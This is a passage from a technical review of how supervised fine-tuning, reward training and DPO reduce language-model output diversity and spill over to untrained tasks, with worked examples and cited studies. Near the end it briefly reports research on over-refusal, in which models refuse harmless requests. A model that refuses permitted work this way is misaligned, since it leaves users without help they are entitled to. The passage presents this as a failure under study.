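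Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of diversity in SFT to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. They also analyse GEM, a loss function that other researchers had proposed as a remedy, and prove that its gradient equals that of cross-entropy on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. Training therefore fits the sharpened copy to the data, which leaves the model itself flatter than the data. With a sharpening temperature of 0.5, if the data split 90% to 10%, the optimal model would split 75% to 25%. They note that in practice training stops before it reaches that optimum.

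Skobelev and colleagues work out when a finite dataset makes a model too repetitive and when it makes it too varied. Imagine fine-tuning the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample from the same target. At a given point in a response, let b(a) be the difference between the model's average probability of token a over all these runs and its probability p(a) under the target. The expected gap in collision probability is then

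E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) b(a).

The variance is the sum of the variances of the token probabilities from run to run. Neither it nor the second term, the squared bias, can be negative, so both push towards repetition. The last term measures how the bias aligns with the target. It is positive if the model's errors add probability mainly to tokens that are already common in the target, and negative if they take probability from those tokens.

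The table applies the formula to the earlier target of four answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for which C is 0.30. The four models in the table are invented.

| Result of fine-tuning | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one randomly drawn example | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | +0.700 |
| Gives every answer 0.25 | 0 | 0.050 | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| Gives the commonest answer 0.94, the others 0.02 each | 0 | 0.409 | +0.176 | +0.585 |
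| Gives the rarest answer 0.94, the others 0.02 each | 0 | 0.961 | −0.376 | +0.585 |

The first model has no bias, because over many runs it gives each answer as often as the target does, but it collapses completely in every run. More data would prevent this collapse. If a model's probabilities equal the frequencies in N examples, the expected gap is (1 − C(p))/N, which is 0.07 for ten examples and 0.007 for a hundred. The second model is more varied than its target because it has not learned that some answers are more common than others. In the last row, the squared bias outweighs the negative alignment, so a negative alignment doesn't guarantee variety.

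To measure the three terms, Skobelev and colleagues invented two artificial languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small networks on each language, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes. For the first language, the networks started from random weights, and the alignment term was negative at every dataset size. The networks' outputs were too varied when the dataset was smallest, but at most other sizes the variance and squared bias outweighed the alignment term and the outputs were too repetitive.

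For the second language, the researchers first trained the networks to favour a few common tokens, which made their collision probability about 5.2 times the target's. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, the ratio was still about 4.5, mostly because of variance between runs. The alignment term had turned negative by then, and it was positive only for datasets of about 2,300 to 21,500 sequences. So the starting model's resemblance to the target did not determine the direction of the error. These networks had at most 28 million parameters, but in the study's survey and programming experiments with real language models, diversity also moved towards the target's as the data grew.

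### A limit on the gap

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the gap in either direction:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

Collision probability depends on two independent responses, so the gap between the target's and the model's collision probabilities can't exceed the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs of responses. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them. Two independent draws have twice the KL divergence of one, so the gap is at most the square root of the KL divergence for a single response.

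KL(p‖q) is also the excess cross-entropy, the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. If the excess is 0.01 nats, the model's collision probability differs from the target's by at most 0.1. If the target's collision probability is 0.30, the model's must lie between 0.20 and 0.40, so its effective number of responses is between 2.5 and 5, compared with the target's 3.3.

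This guarantee is useful for a survey answer but weak for a long response, because the excess accumulates over tokens. An average excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens, and the bound then allows a gap of 1, which is no restriction. To guarantee a gap below 0.1 over the same length, the average excess would have to be no more than 0.0001 nats per token. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative for their programs, which can run to hundreds of tokens.

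The bound is also loose for open-ended requests. If a thousand different stories are equally likely under the target, the collision probability (the chance that two samples match) is 0.001. A gap of 0.1 would allow the model to repeat itself 101 times as often, as if it had only about ten equally likely stories. The bound concerns closeness to the target rather than variety, so if the target is a repetitive teacher model, a small excess loss guarantees that the student is repetitive too.

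### The optimum under a reward

A model trained on a reward has no distribution of examples to copy. Skobelev and colleagues therefore split the gap between a reward-trained model and human responses into estimation error, which more data may remove, and the difference between the objective's optimum and the human distribution, which will remain regardless of how much data there is.

The optimum has an exact formula. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of response y to some prompt, π(y) the trained model's, and r(y) the reward. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

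J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The second sum is KL(π‖π₀), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Combining the two sums gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log{π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}.

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, produces one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is negative unless π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Maximising reward with the penalty is therefore equivalent to matching the distribution π*.

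Taking the ratio of two responses removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] × exp{[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β}.

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio between the two responses' probabilities doesn't change. Suppose a model solves the birdseed problem by multiplication 30% of the time, solves it by adding up the days 2% of the time, and gets it wrong 68% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a small β, the wrong answers nearly disappear and the two methods rise to about 94% and 6%, which keeps their ratio at 15 to 1. A larger β would leave more wrong answers but the same ratio. Training therefore makes the responses much less varied overall without changing the variety among correct ones.

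Unequal rewards have a large effect. Suppose two descriptions of the oak table are equally likely at first, and a reward model scores one 0.1 higher.

| β | Factor by which the ratio changes | Share of the better-scored description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | practically 100% |

A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so small and perhaps meaningless differences can decide which description survives.

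These differences may be systematic. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that human raters tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. If the reward includes a term α log π₀(y) for this preference, and the responses are otherwise equally good, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, for example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03.

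### Is the objective built to collapse?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from these ratios that loss of diversity is the expected result of training that works correctly. With the weak penalties in common use, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. When rewards are equal, it never favours a rarer correct response over a more common one. Better exploration or more computing power would not help, because the distribution that training aims for itself lacks diversity.

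They reject the common explanation that the direction of the KL divergence causes the loss of diversity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the two directions behind this explanation. SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(p‖q), which heavily penalises missing part of the target. Reward training with the KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), which lets a model settle on one peak of the target and ignore another. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in RLVR to the reverse KL and seeks a remedy in other divergences.

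GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the contrast matters when a model is too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible model can fit both peaks with either direction of KL. They also calculate that the optimum under a forward penalty, KL(π₀‖π), is βπ₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution differs from the reverse-penalty optimum, but two equally rewarded responses still have the same probability ratio as under π₀.

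Their case is strongest when rewards are unequal. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but a response with odds of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

"Designed to mode collapse" is too strong a description when rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if all the high-reward responses have a high probability, so a split of 94% and 6% fails their standard. But training has not reduced the variety among correct solutions relative to the starting model, and it has made the rarer method three times as common.

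The formula itself does not require a collapse either. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward that is positive for responses the starting model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. The optimum is then exactly the desired mixture of two peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues use a similar idea in their remedy, which raises the rewards of good but unlikely responses until they match a likely one. In the birdseed example with a β of 0.02, a bonus of only 0.054 would make the two correct methods equally common.

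In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. With a modified reward, many runs gave both numbers about equally often. The theory for equal rewards doesn't predict the collapse in the ordinary runs. At the optimum, 1 and 2 would have kept the ratio they had in the starting model, and no run would have settled on 2.

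A second experiment used real chat requests and a learned reward model, whose unequal scores should favour collapse. Two standard algorithms reduced the average number of distinct responses from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, both well within the margin of error. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while diversity of wording rose. One possible reason the responses did not collapse is that training stopped far from the optimum. In both experiments, the final distribution differed from what the formula for the optimum suggests.

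### How entropy changes during training

The optimum also doesn't apply to runs without a KL penalty, which are common in RLVR. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty to zero by default. Without the penalty, a model that always multiplies and one that uses both methods for the birdseed earn the same average reward, so the objective doesn't determine which one training will produce. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when rewards are unequal, maximising the average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and a KL penalty only opposes it.

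To see what happens along the way, Cui and colleagues analyse single updates. In their simplified model, each possible action a, such as a token or a whole answer, has its own score. An average update changes the score by

η π(a) A(a),

where η is the size of the step and the advantage A(a) is the reward for a minus the average reward. The factor π(a) is there because the model learns only from responses it has sampled, so it reinforces common ones more often.

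This helps to explain the experiment with 1 and 2, as the birdseed problem shows. Both correct methods have an advantage of 0.68, but multiplication is 15 times as likely, so its score rises 15 times as much. After one update with η equal to 1, multiplication is about 18 times as likely as the other correct method, even though both earn the same reward. A strong enough KL penalty would eventually restore the old ratio, but a weak one acts slowly. Chance also matters because a real update uses a limited number of samples, so an early run of 2s could start the same process in favour of 2.

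For the entropy of the distribution, Cui and colleagues derive

change in H ≈ −η Cov[log π(a), π(a) A(a)].

The covariance is positive when likely actions tend to have high advantages. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the likely token earns the reward, the covariance is 0.036, so an update with η = 1 lowers the entropy by about 0.036 nats from 0.325. If the unlikely token earns it, the covariance is −0.036 and the entropy rises by about as much.

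That rise is temporary. As training makes the unlikely token more probable, the entropy climbs to its maximum of 0.69 nats, when the two tokens are equally likely, and then falls towards zero. If the model already favoured the better token, its entropy falls from the start. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stayed mostly positive in their runs.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, generalize the simple law to networks in which changing one token's probability also affects the probabilities of others. The simple law follows if these side effects are zero. They conclude that entropy will fall even under the most cautious algorithms if the starting model's probabilities already agree well with the rewards.

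They also show that details of the software affect how much entropy is lost. A widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), reuses each batch of samples for several updates, which amplifies the loss. To keep the model from changing too fast, PPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by a set factor, often 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore stops at about 0.012, while one at 0.9 never reaches the limit because its probability can't exceed 1. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 while keeping the lower one at 0.8 lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens grow more, and this stabilised the entropy in the experiments of Petrenko and colleagues.

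Many systems round the logarithms of the probabilities to a 16-bit format, and Petrenko and colleagues prove that this makes the calculated growth factor too high on average. Unlikely tokens then hit the upper limit too early, which lowers entropy further. Some of the collapse in a given run may therefore come from its number format rather than its reward or data. Such complications may also explain why *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found entropy changes that contradict the simple law in training with these limits.

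### What DPO leaves undetermined

As Skobelev and colleagues note, if DPO's assumptions about preferences hold, its optimum has the same form as π*, so the earlier results about ratios apply. But its loss on a single pair constrains the model much less than one might expect. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, the loss is

−log σ(β{log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − log[π(d)/π₀(d)]}),

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. The loss therefore falls whenever the rejected response loses proportionally more than the chosen one, even if both become less likely.

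Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start at a probability of 0.10, and all other responses share the remaining 0.80. These two results have exactly the same loss:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Intended result | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Unintended result | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

In both cases the chosen response has become five times as likely relative to the rejected one. In the unintended result, however, the chosen response is half as likely as before, and most of the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair. These could be good, bad or nonsensical, since the pair contains no information about them.

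If each response had its own separate score, DPO's update would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, so the chosen response would always become more probable. But responses share weights, so when the two have many words in common, lowering the rejected response's probability can lower the chosen one's too.

Rejecting an already unlikely response can also make the model more certain of the output it already favored. After the two responses diverge, training lowers the probability of the rejected response's tokens without directly raising an alternative. Suppose the next token has three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rejected response contains the last. A step that makes this token less likely lowers its score and raises the others' scores in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, the probabilities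 become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.69 nats. The middle token becomes less likely even though it wasn't in the rejected response.

If the data always prefer the same response in a pair, the loss also has no minimum at any finite difference. Pushing the rejected response's probability closer to zero always lowers the loss slightly, for any value of β. How far the probability falls in practice depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate.

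### Prompts outside the training data

These results apply to the prompts a model trains on and do not settle what happens on other tasks. The loss for the furniture shop's SFT is an average over furniture prompts, with no term for boat names, so a model that still suggests Kittiwake and Marguerite can have the same loss as one that always suggests Serenity. A KL penalty that covers only the training prompts, as in the objective above, does not directly protect the boat names either. If every prompt had its own parameters, neither kind of training would affect the boat names. In a real network, the two kinds of prompt share most of the weights, and neither the collision bound nor the formula for π* determines how changing those weights will affect boat names.

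## Why training on one task can change others

The model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so a training step that improves the furniture descriptions can also raise or lower the score of "Serenity" as a boat name.

How much it does so depends on two gradients. Let g₁ be the gradient of the training loss on a furniture prompt, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let g₂ be the gradient of the score z of "Serenity" on the boat prompt. A training step of size η changes the weights by −η g₁, so

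change in z ≈ −η g₁ · g₂.

The dot product is zero if the two prompts depend on different weights, or if the effects of the shared weights cancel out. Otherwise the boat score changes.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) extends this calculation to the probabilities of all tokens. The change on an untrained prompt depends on how far the model's probabilities on the trained prompt are from their target, and on the dot products between the gradients of the token scores on the two prompts. For example, training a network that reads handwritten digits on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for that image and for similar-looking images of a 9, but has little effect on images that look different. The paper suggests that a language model may similarly answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer it was trained to give to another.

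### The spillover theorem

That formula covers a single training step. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on the total change after training. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs over a chosen set of off-target inputs.

A model with two weights is enough to see the idea. Suppose its output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the furniture prompt has the inputs (1, 1), and the boat prompt has the inputs (1, 0). The shop wants the furniture output to rise by 1. Many changes to the weights would achieve this, including these three:

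| Change in weights | Distance moved | Change in furniture output | Change in boat output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the furniture prompt ends at (0.5, 0.5), because the gradient always points along (1, 1). This is the shortest move that produces the desired furniture output, but it also changes the boat output. The longer move (0, 1) would not change the boat output, but gradient descent would never take it without some information about boats.

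The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all weight changes formed by adding multiples of the gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples. With m examples and k outputs per example, it has up to mk dimensions. In the small model, it is the line through the origin and (1, 1).

Tangent-space overlap measures how much movement within this space affects off-target inputs. If J is the table of gradients of the model's outputs on an input x, a small weight change v changes those outputs by about Jv. The overlap γ is given by

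γ² = the smallest value of E‖Jv‖² / ‖v‖² for any v in the tangent space,

where E is the average over off-target inputs. If γ is above zero, training can't move the weights in any of its available directions without changing the off-target outputs. In the small model γ² is 0.5.

With the outputs on their original scale, the theorem is

spillover ≥ c (γ‖r₀‖ / M)².

Here ‖r₀‖ is the distance between the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples and their targets before training, M is the largest change in those outputs per unit of movement in the weights, and c is a constant. In the small model, γ‖r₀‖/M is 0.71 × 1/1.41 = 0.5, which is exactly the change in the boat output.

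Fine-tuning has to change the outputs on its examples by ‖r₀‖. Moving the weights by one unit changes these outputs by at most about M, so the weights must move by at least ‖r₀‖/M, or half that once the proof allows for nonlinearity. Almost all of this movement stays within the tangent space, because each step of gradient descent is a combination of the examples' gradients. The gradients turn slightly as the weights change, but this moves the weights outside the space by an amount at most proportional to ‖r₀‖², which is negligible if ‖r₀‖ is small. Each unit of movement inside the space changes the off-target outputs by a root mean square of at least γ, so multiplying γ by the minimum distance gives the bound.

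### Why a small movement is not enough

Developers often try to protect a model's other abilities by keeping the weights close to where they started, with a low learning rate, early stopping or a penalty on movement. The theorem gives a reason to doubt that this works, since its proof relies on the weights staying close. Any run that fits its examples must move the weights at least the minimum distance needed to fit them, and that is enough for spillover. Halving the move in the small model to (0.25, 0.25) would halve the change in the boat output, but also the improvement on furniture.

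To test this, Awasthi and colleagues trained small models on artificial data from two populations, A and B. The inputs in each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and they varied how many of the six directions the populations shared. After pretraining on both, they fine-tuned the models on 32 examples from A with altered labels and measured the squared change in outputs on B. In a linear model, this change rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared. In a network with one attention layer, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. When they fine-tuned the attention network on 100 examples, penalizing changes to the weights kept them much closer to their starting values, but outputs on B still changed substantially when the populations shared many directions.

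In another test, they spread B's inputs further from A's, and spillover increased. They conclude that closeness between inputs doesn't explain spillover. The result is less surprising for the linear model, because its gradient is the input itself, so larger inputs automatically bring larger changes. Still, it is a counterexample to the idea that a prompt is safe from spillover if it is far enough from the training data.

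The distance the weights move is also a poor guide in real language models. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with evolution strategies, which try random changes to all the weights. In four models, evolution strategies moved the weights 40.7 to 44.1 times as far as GRPO did. The paper suggests that much of the extra movement may have been in directions with little effect on the reward.

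For language models, probabilities are a more natural measure of drift than raw outputs. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses the average KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on a set of reference prompts. For a small weight change Δ, this is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the probabilities on those prompts are to weight changes in each direction. The method selects fine-tuning examples whose combined update improves the target task while avoiding the sensitive directions. In experiments on coding, medical questions, emotional support and instruction following, it reduced drift in the chosen reference behaviour, and performance on the target task remained competitive with other selection methods. The amount of spillover therefore depends on the training examples as well as the task, because different examples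 of the same task have different gradients, and some do less damage to other behaviour.

Factual edits, which each change a single association in a model, vary widely in how much they affect other behaviour. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) sorted 10,000 edits to Llama and GPT-J by a geometric measure of how easy they are to make. The easiest edits usually succeeded but disturbed unrelated behaviour significantly, while the hardest tended to fail and did little harm. The theorem's bound likewise grows with the change that training achieves on its own examples. But a successful edit can also have almost no general effect, as in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), where a single edit left overall cross-entropy essentially unchanged in all 20 trials. However, an average over general text could hide changes in closely related facts.

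### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to squared loss and assumes that training fits its examples exactly. Language models train on cross-entropy, and no finite scores reduce that loss to zero when the target is a single correct token.

The theorem also requires the number of training examples to be small. γ is a minimum over all directions in the tangent space, so a single direction with no effect on other tasks makes it zero, and each new example can add such directions. The number of outputs must be much smaller than the number of weights, which is a severe restriction for a language model because it has a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one 100-token description of a table has five million outputs, and 3,000 such descriptions have 15 billion, more than the number of weights in many models. Spillover may well occur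 in the furniture shop's model, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Another assumption is that training is "lazy", meaning the weights move so little that the gradients hardly change. Some evidence from language models supports this. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that a fixed-gradient approximation often described fine-tuning well when the task was written as a natural prompt. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. The assumption is therefore reasonable for light fine-tuning, but riskier for a long reinforcement-learning run.

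Awasthi and colleagues tested only linear models, two-layer networks and the small attention network. They propose their geometry as an explanation for emergent misalignment, but acknowledge that confirming it would take a detailed study of real language models. Other researchers have run more direct experiments on emergent misalignment.

Even a low gradient overlap isn't a guarantee of safety if the gradients are those of the loss. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) splits the damage that training on domain B does to domain A into two parts:

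damage = g · δ + ½‖δ‖²κ,

where δ is the weight change, g is the gradient of A's loss, and κ is the average curvature of that loss along δ. If the model is already close to its best on A, g is nearly zero, so the gradient term predicts almost no damage whatever B's data are. A small movement in a sharply curved direction can nevertheless do a lot. The make-up of the data may affect curvature too. In experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* found that curvature became more important as fine-tuning data made up a larger share of the training mix. But those experiments measured how later training undoes fine-tuning, rather than how fine-tuning affects other tasks.

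### A change in outputs need not be a collapse

When the theorem applies, it guarantees that outputs on other tasks change, but not that their entropy falls, because a squared change is positive whether the model becomes more certain, less certain or certain of something else.

Suppose a model chooses between two boat names, Kittiwake and Serenity, and gives them scores, or logits, of 1 and 0. The entropy is 0.58 nats. The model then trains only on furniture, and the boat logits change in one of these ways:

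| Effect on the boat prompt | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Squared change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 0 | 73%, 27% | 0.58 nats | 0 |
| A shared scale triples | 3, 0 | 95%, 5% | 0.19 nats | 4 |
| Serenity gains 1 | 1, 1 | 50%, 50% | 0.69 nats | 1 |
| Serenity gains 2 | 1, 2 | 27%, 73% | 0.58 nats | 4 |

Tripling the scale has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of one-third, and removes two-thirds of the entropy. Adding 2 to Serenity's logit produces just as large a squared change, but it only swaps the two names' probabilities, which leaves the entropy unchanged. KL divergence doesn't show which change reduces entropy either. The divergence of the new distribution from the original is 0.27 nats for the tripled scale and 0.46 nats for the swap.

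Although a large drift is hard to interpret, a very small one can rule out a large collapse. Jung and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that the probability of any set of responses rises by at most √(D/2) on average, where D is the average KL divergence. If D is 0.02 nats, the probability of "Serenity" can't have risen by more than 10 percentage points on average.

For small changes, entropy on the boat prompt falls if spillover mostly raises the scores of names that were already likely. Cui and colleagues found the same condition for reinforcement learning. The definition of tangent-space overlap does not guarantee this condition, so the case for general collapse also requires a mechanism that systematically raises the scores of likely responses across tasks.

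### Trajectory lock-in

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, a 2026 ICML paper, studies how narrow training damages a model's broad capabilities. Its main finding, which it calls trajectory lock-in, is that runs under the same basic conditions fall on a single curve when performance on the narrow task is plotted against broad generalisation during training. Many techniques for stabilising training change only how fast a run moves along that curve. For example, a stabilised run might take three times as many steps as an ordinary run to reach a given task loss, but have lost just as much general ability by that point.

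The paper also describes a "drift paradox", in which two runs move their weights a similar distance but end up with very different general abilities. This fits the spillover theorem's emphasis on direction. According to the paper, a run can escape the curve only if its updates turn towards directions in which the loss curves more gently, a change it calls a "spectral bifurcation". General ability then improves at the same level of training performance.

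The paper reports that these findings hold across model scales and modalities. Its abstract doesn't name the models or tasks or give effect sizes, so it is weak evidence about how much ability a model typically loses in fine-tuning.

Other results support a loose version of lock-in. A study reproduced in HackerNoon's *Does LoRA Fine Tuning Help AI Models Forget Less* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of Llama 2 on mathematics and code. The two methods seemed to follow the same tradeoff between learning and forgetting, with LoRA doing less of both. There were exceptions, especially in instruction tuning for code, where LoRA sometimes learned about as much as full fine-tuning but forgot less.

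It is harder to defend the strict claim that equal performance on the target task always comes with equal degradation elsewhere. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a lower learning rate substantially reduced general degradation while performance on the target domain stayed comparable, so the lower rate did more than slow the run down. None of the methods tested removed the trade-off completely. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) proposes a way to repair a model after fine-tuning, using only its weights before and after, while keeping what it has learned about the target task. Such a repair can work only to the extent that the damage is separable from the learning.

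All of this concerns lost capability, which can occur without lost variety. For example, a model that loses the ability to do arithmetic may spread its probability over more answers than before.

### What could carry low entropy across tasks

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives the most developed account of how training could raise confidence on many prompts at once. To score each possible next token, a language model's last layer takes a list of numbers representing the text so far, called its features, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token. If training rewards a token in one context, it adds a multiple of that context's features to the token's row. The token's score then rises in every other context whose features point in a similar direction.

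Tomihari measured an average cosine similarity between features from different samples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. For features of equal length, a similarity of 0.61 means that if this part of the update raises a token's score by 1 in the trained context, it raises that score by 0.61 in the other context. Tomihari proves that as long as the features never point in opposing directions, rewarding a token makes this part of the update favour that token over all others in every context.

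A small increase in a token's score lowers the entropy on another prompt only if the token is already likely there. If training on the furniture data teaches the model to open with "Crafted" and slightly raises that word's score on the boat prompt, an unlikely option becomes more likely and the entropy rises. A large enough increase would lower the entropy by making every reply start with "Crafted". An opening such as "The" or "Here" may already be common on both prompts, so raising its score would make both more predictable. Training changes the features as well as the last layer, so the rest of the network can also reinforce or cancel the effect.

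Narrow training could therefore plausibly affect other tasks by changing the first tokens of a response, which influence everything that follows. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO on a general set of chat requests and found that the entropy of the first token fell steadily, while sampled responses became more alike in meaning and style. Because the training data were broad, this doesn't show that narrow training has the same effect on unrelated tasks. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses first tokens to explain over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. It cites earlier work which found that the first token largely determines whether a model refuses. Over-refusal clearly shows a stock response spreading too far, but mainly to prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

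The simplest explanation for a collapse on all tasks would be that training increases a general confidence scale, which would act like a permanently lower temperature. The evidence for this is poor. Tomihari found that the size of the last layer's matrix hardly changed between SFT and GRPO. After one pass of reinforcement learning, first-token entropy averaged 1.52 nats on high-reward data and 2.44 on low-reward data, which Tomihari takes as a sign that training didn't sharpen all predictions uniformly. However, the two groups may have differed before training, and the scale could also grow through the features instead of the matrix. Earlier work that Tomihari cites found that the matrix grew substantially when researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the last layer alone.

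Training could also carry a format from one task to another by raising the scores of tokens for headings, bullets or line breaks. When Tomihari trained only the last layer with reinforcement learning, the five tokens whose rows changed most included the end-of-text marker, a line break and "Supplementary". With ordinary GRPO, they were mostly words such as "bringing" and "Several". A large change could make a token either more or less likely, so this shows only that structural tokens can be among those that training changes most. Researchers quoted in VentureBeat's *Retraining only small parts of AI models can cut costs* tried to avoid a general bias in the outputs by freezing the matrix that passes the result of each layer's feed-forward block to later layers. Two models that handle images and text learned about as much as when the whole block was trainable, and forgot little. This is consistent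 with a shared output bias causing some of the forgetting, but such a bias could change the format of responses without making their content less varied.

Shorter responses are the possible mechanism with the least direct evidence, but they could link low entropy to simplicity. All responses use the same end marker, so a model trained on short labels might learn to stop early on other tasks too. A much shorter explanation of why bread rises would have lower whole-response entropy even if the average entropy per token stayed the same, and it would probably leave out the roles of sugar, gas and gluten.

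## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on one task can give that task's short answers to other tasks as well. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), in which the model answers "True" or "False" according to whether one sentence follows from another. They then gave it unrelated tasks, with a worked example in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its translations from English into German were also "True" or "False".

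When asked to summarize a report on Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix, the fine-tuned model replied "True". The original model wrote a sentence, though it wrongly named the British Grand Prix. Wang and colleagues did not measure diversity, but the fine-tuned model's responses were simplistic and low in entropy on tasks outside the training data, because they were limited to two labels.

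| Task not in the training data | Original model | After RTE training | After RTE training with ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB, another true-or-false task (accuracy) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA (exact matches) | 17.6 | 0.15 | 17.6 |
| Web questions (exact matches) | 9.7 | 0.05 | 11.1 |
| English to German (BLEU, a translation score) | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| News summaries (Rouge-2, an overlap score) | 6.4 | 0 | 7.0 |

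The average score over all eight test tasks obscures most of this damage. It fell only from 17.5 to 15.4, because a large gain on CB largely offset near-total failure on six other tasks.

Wang and colleagues shuffled the RTE labels to find out when the model learns the format. From the shuffled data, the model can still learn to answer "True" or "False", but not when each is correct. At the first training step, the gradients from the real and the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction, so the model was mostly learning the format. After 400 steps, their cosine similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

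Their remedy, Prompt Tuning with Model Tuning (ProMoT), first freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short series of number lists placed in front of the input, which learns much of the format. It then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with it in place, so the model itself needs to learn less of the format. For tasks with other formats, the user removes the soft prompt. Accuracy on RTE was 92.8%, against 92.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, and scores for quiz answers and summaries returned to at least their original levels. Training the soft prompt and the model at the same time did not help, with a TriviaQA score of 0.75.

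Adding a second task to the data helped on some evaluations. After ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of RTE and English-to-French translation, the TriviaQA score was 15.8, close to the original, but the news summary score was still only 0.4. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) classes this kind of format specialisation as forgetting, but says it often starts early and may leave a model's deeper knowledge intact.

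### Short answers from instruction-tuned models

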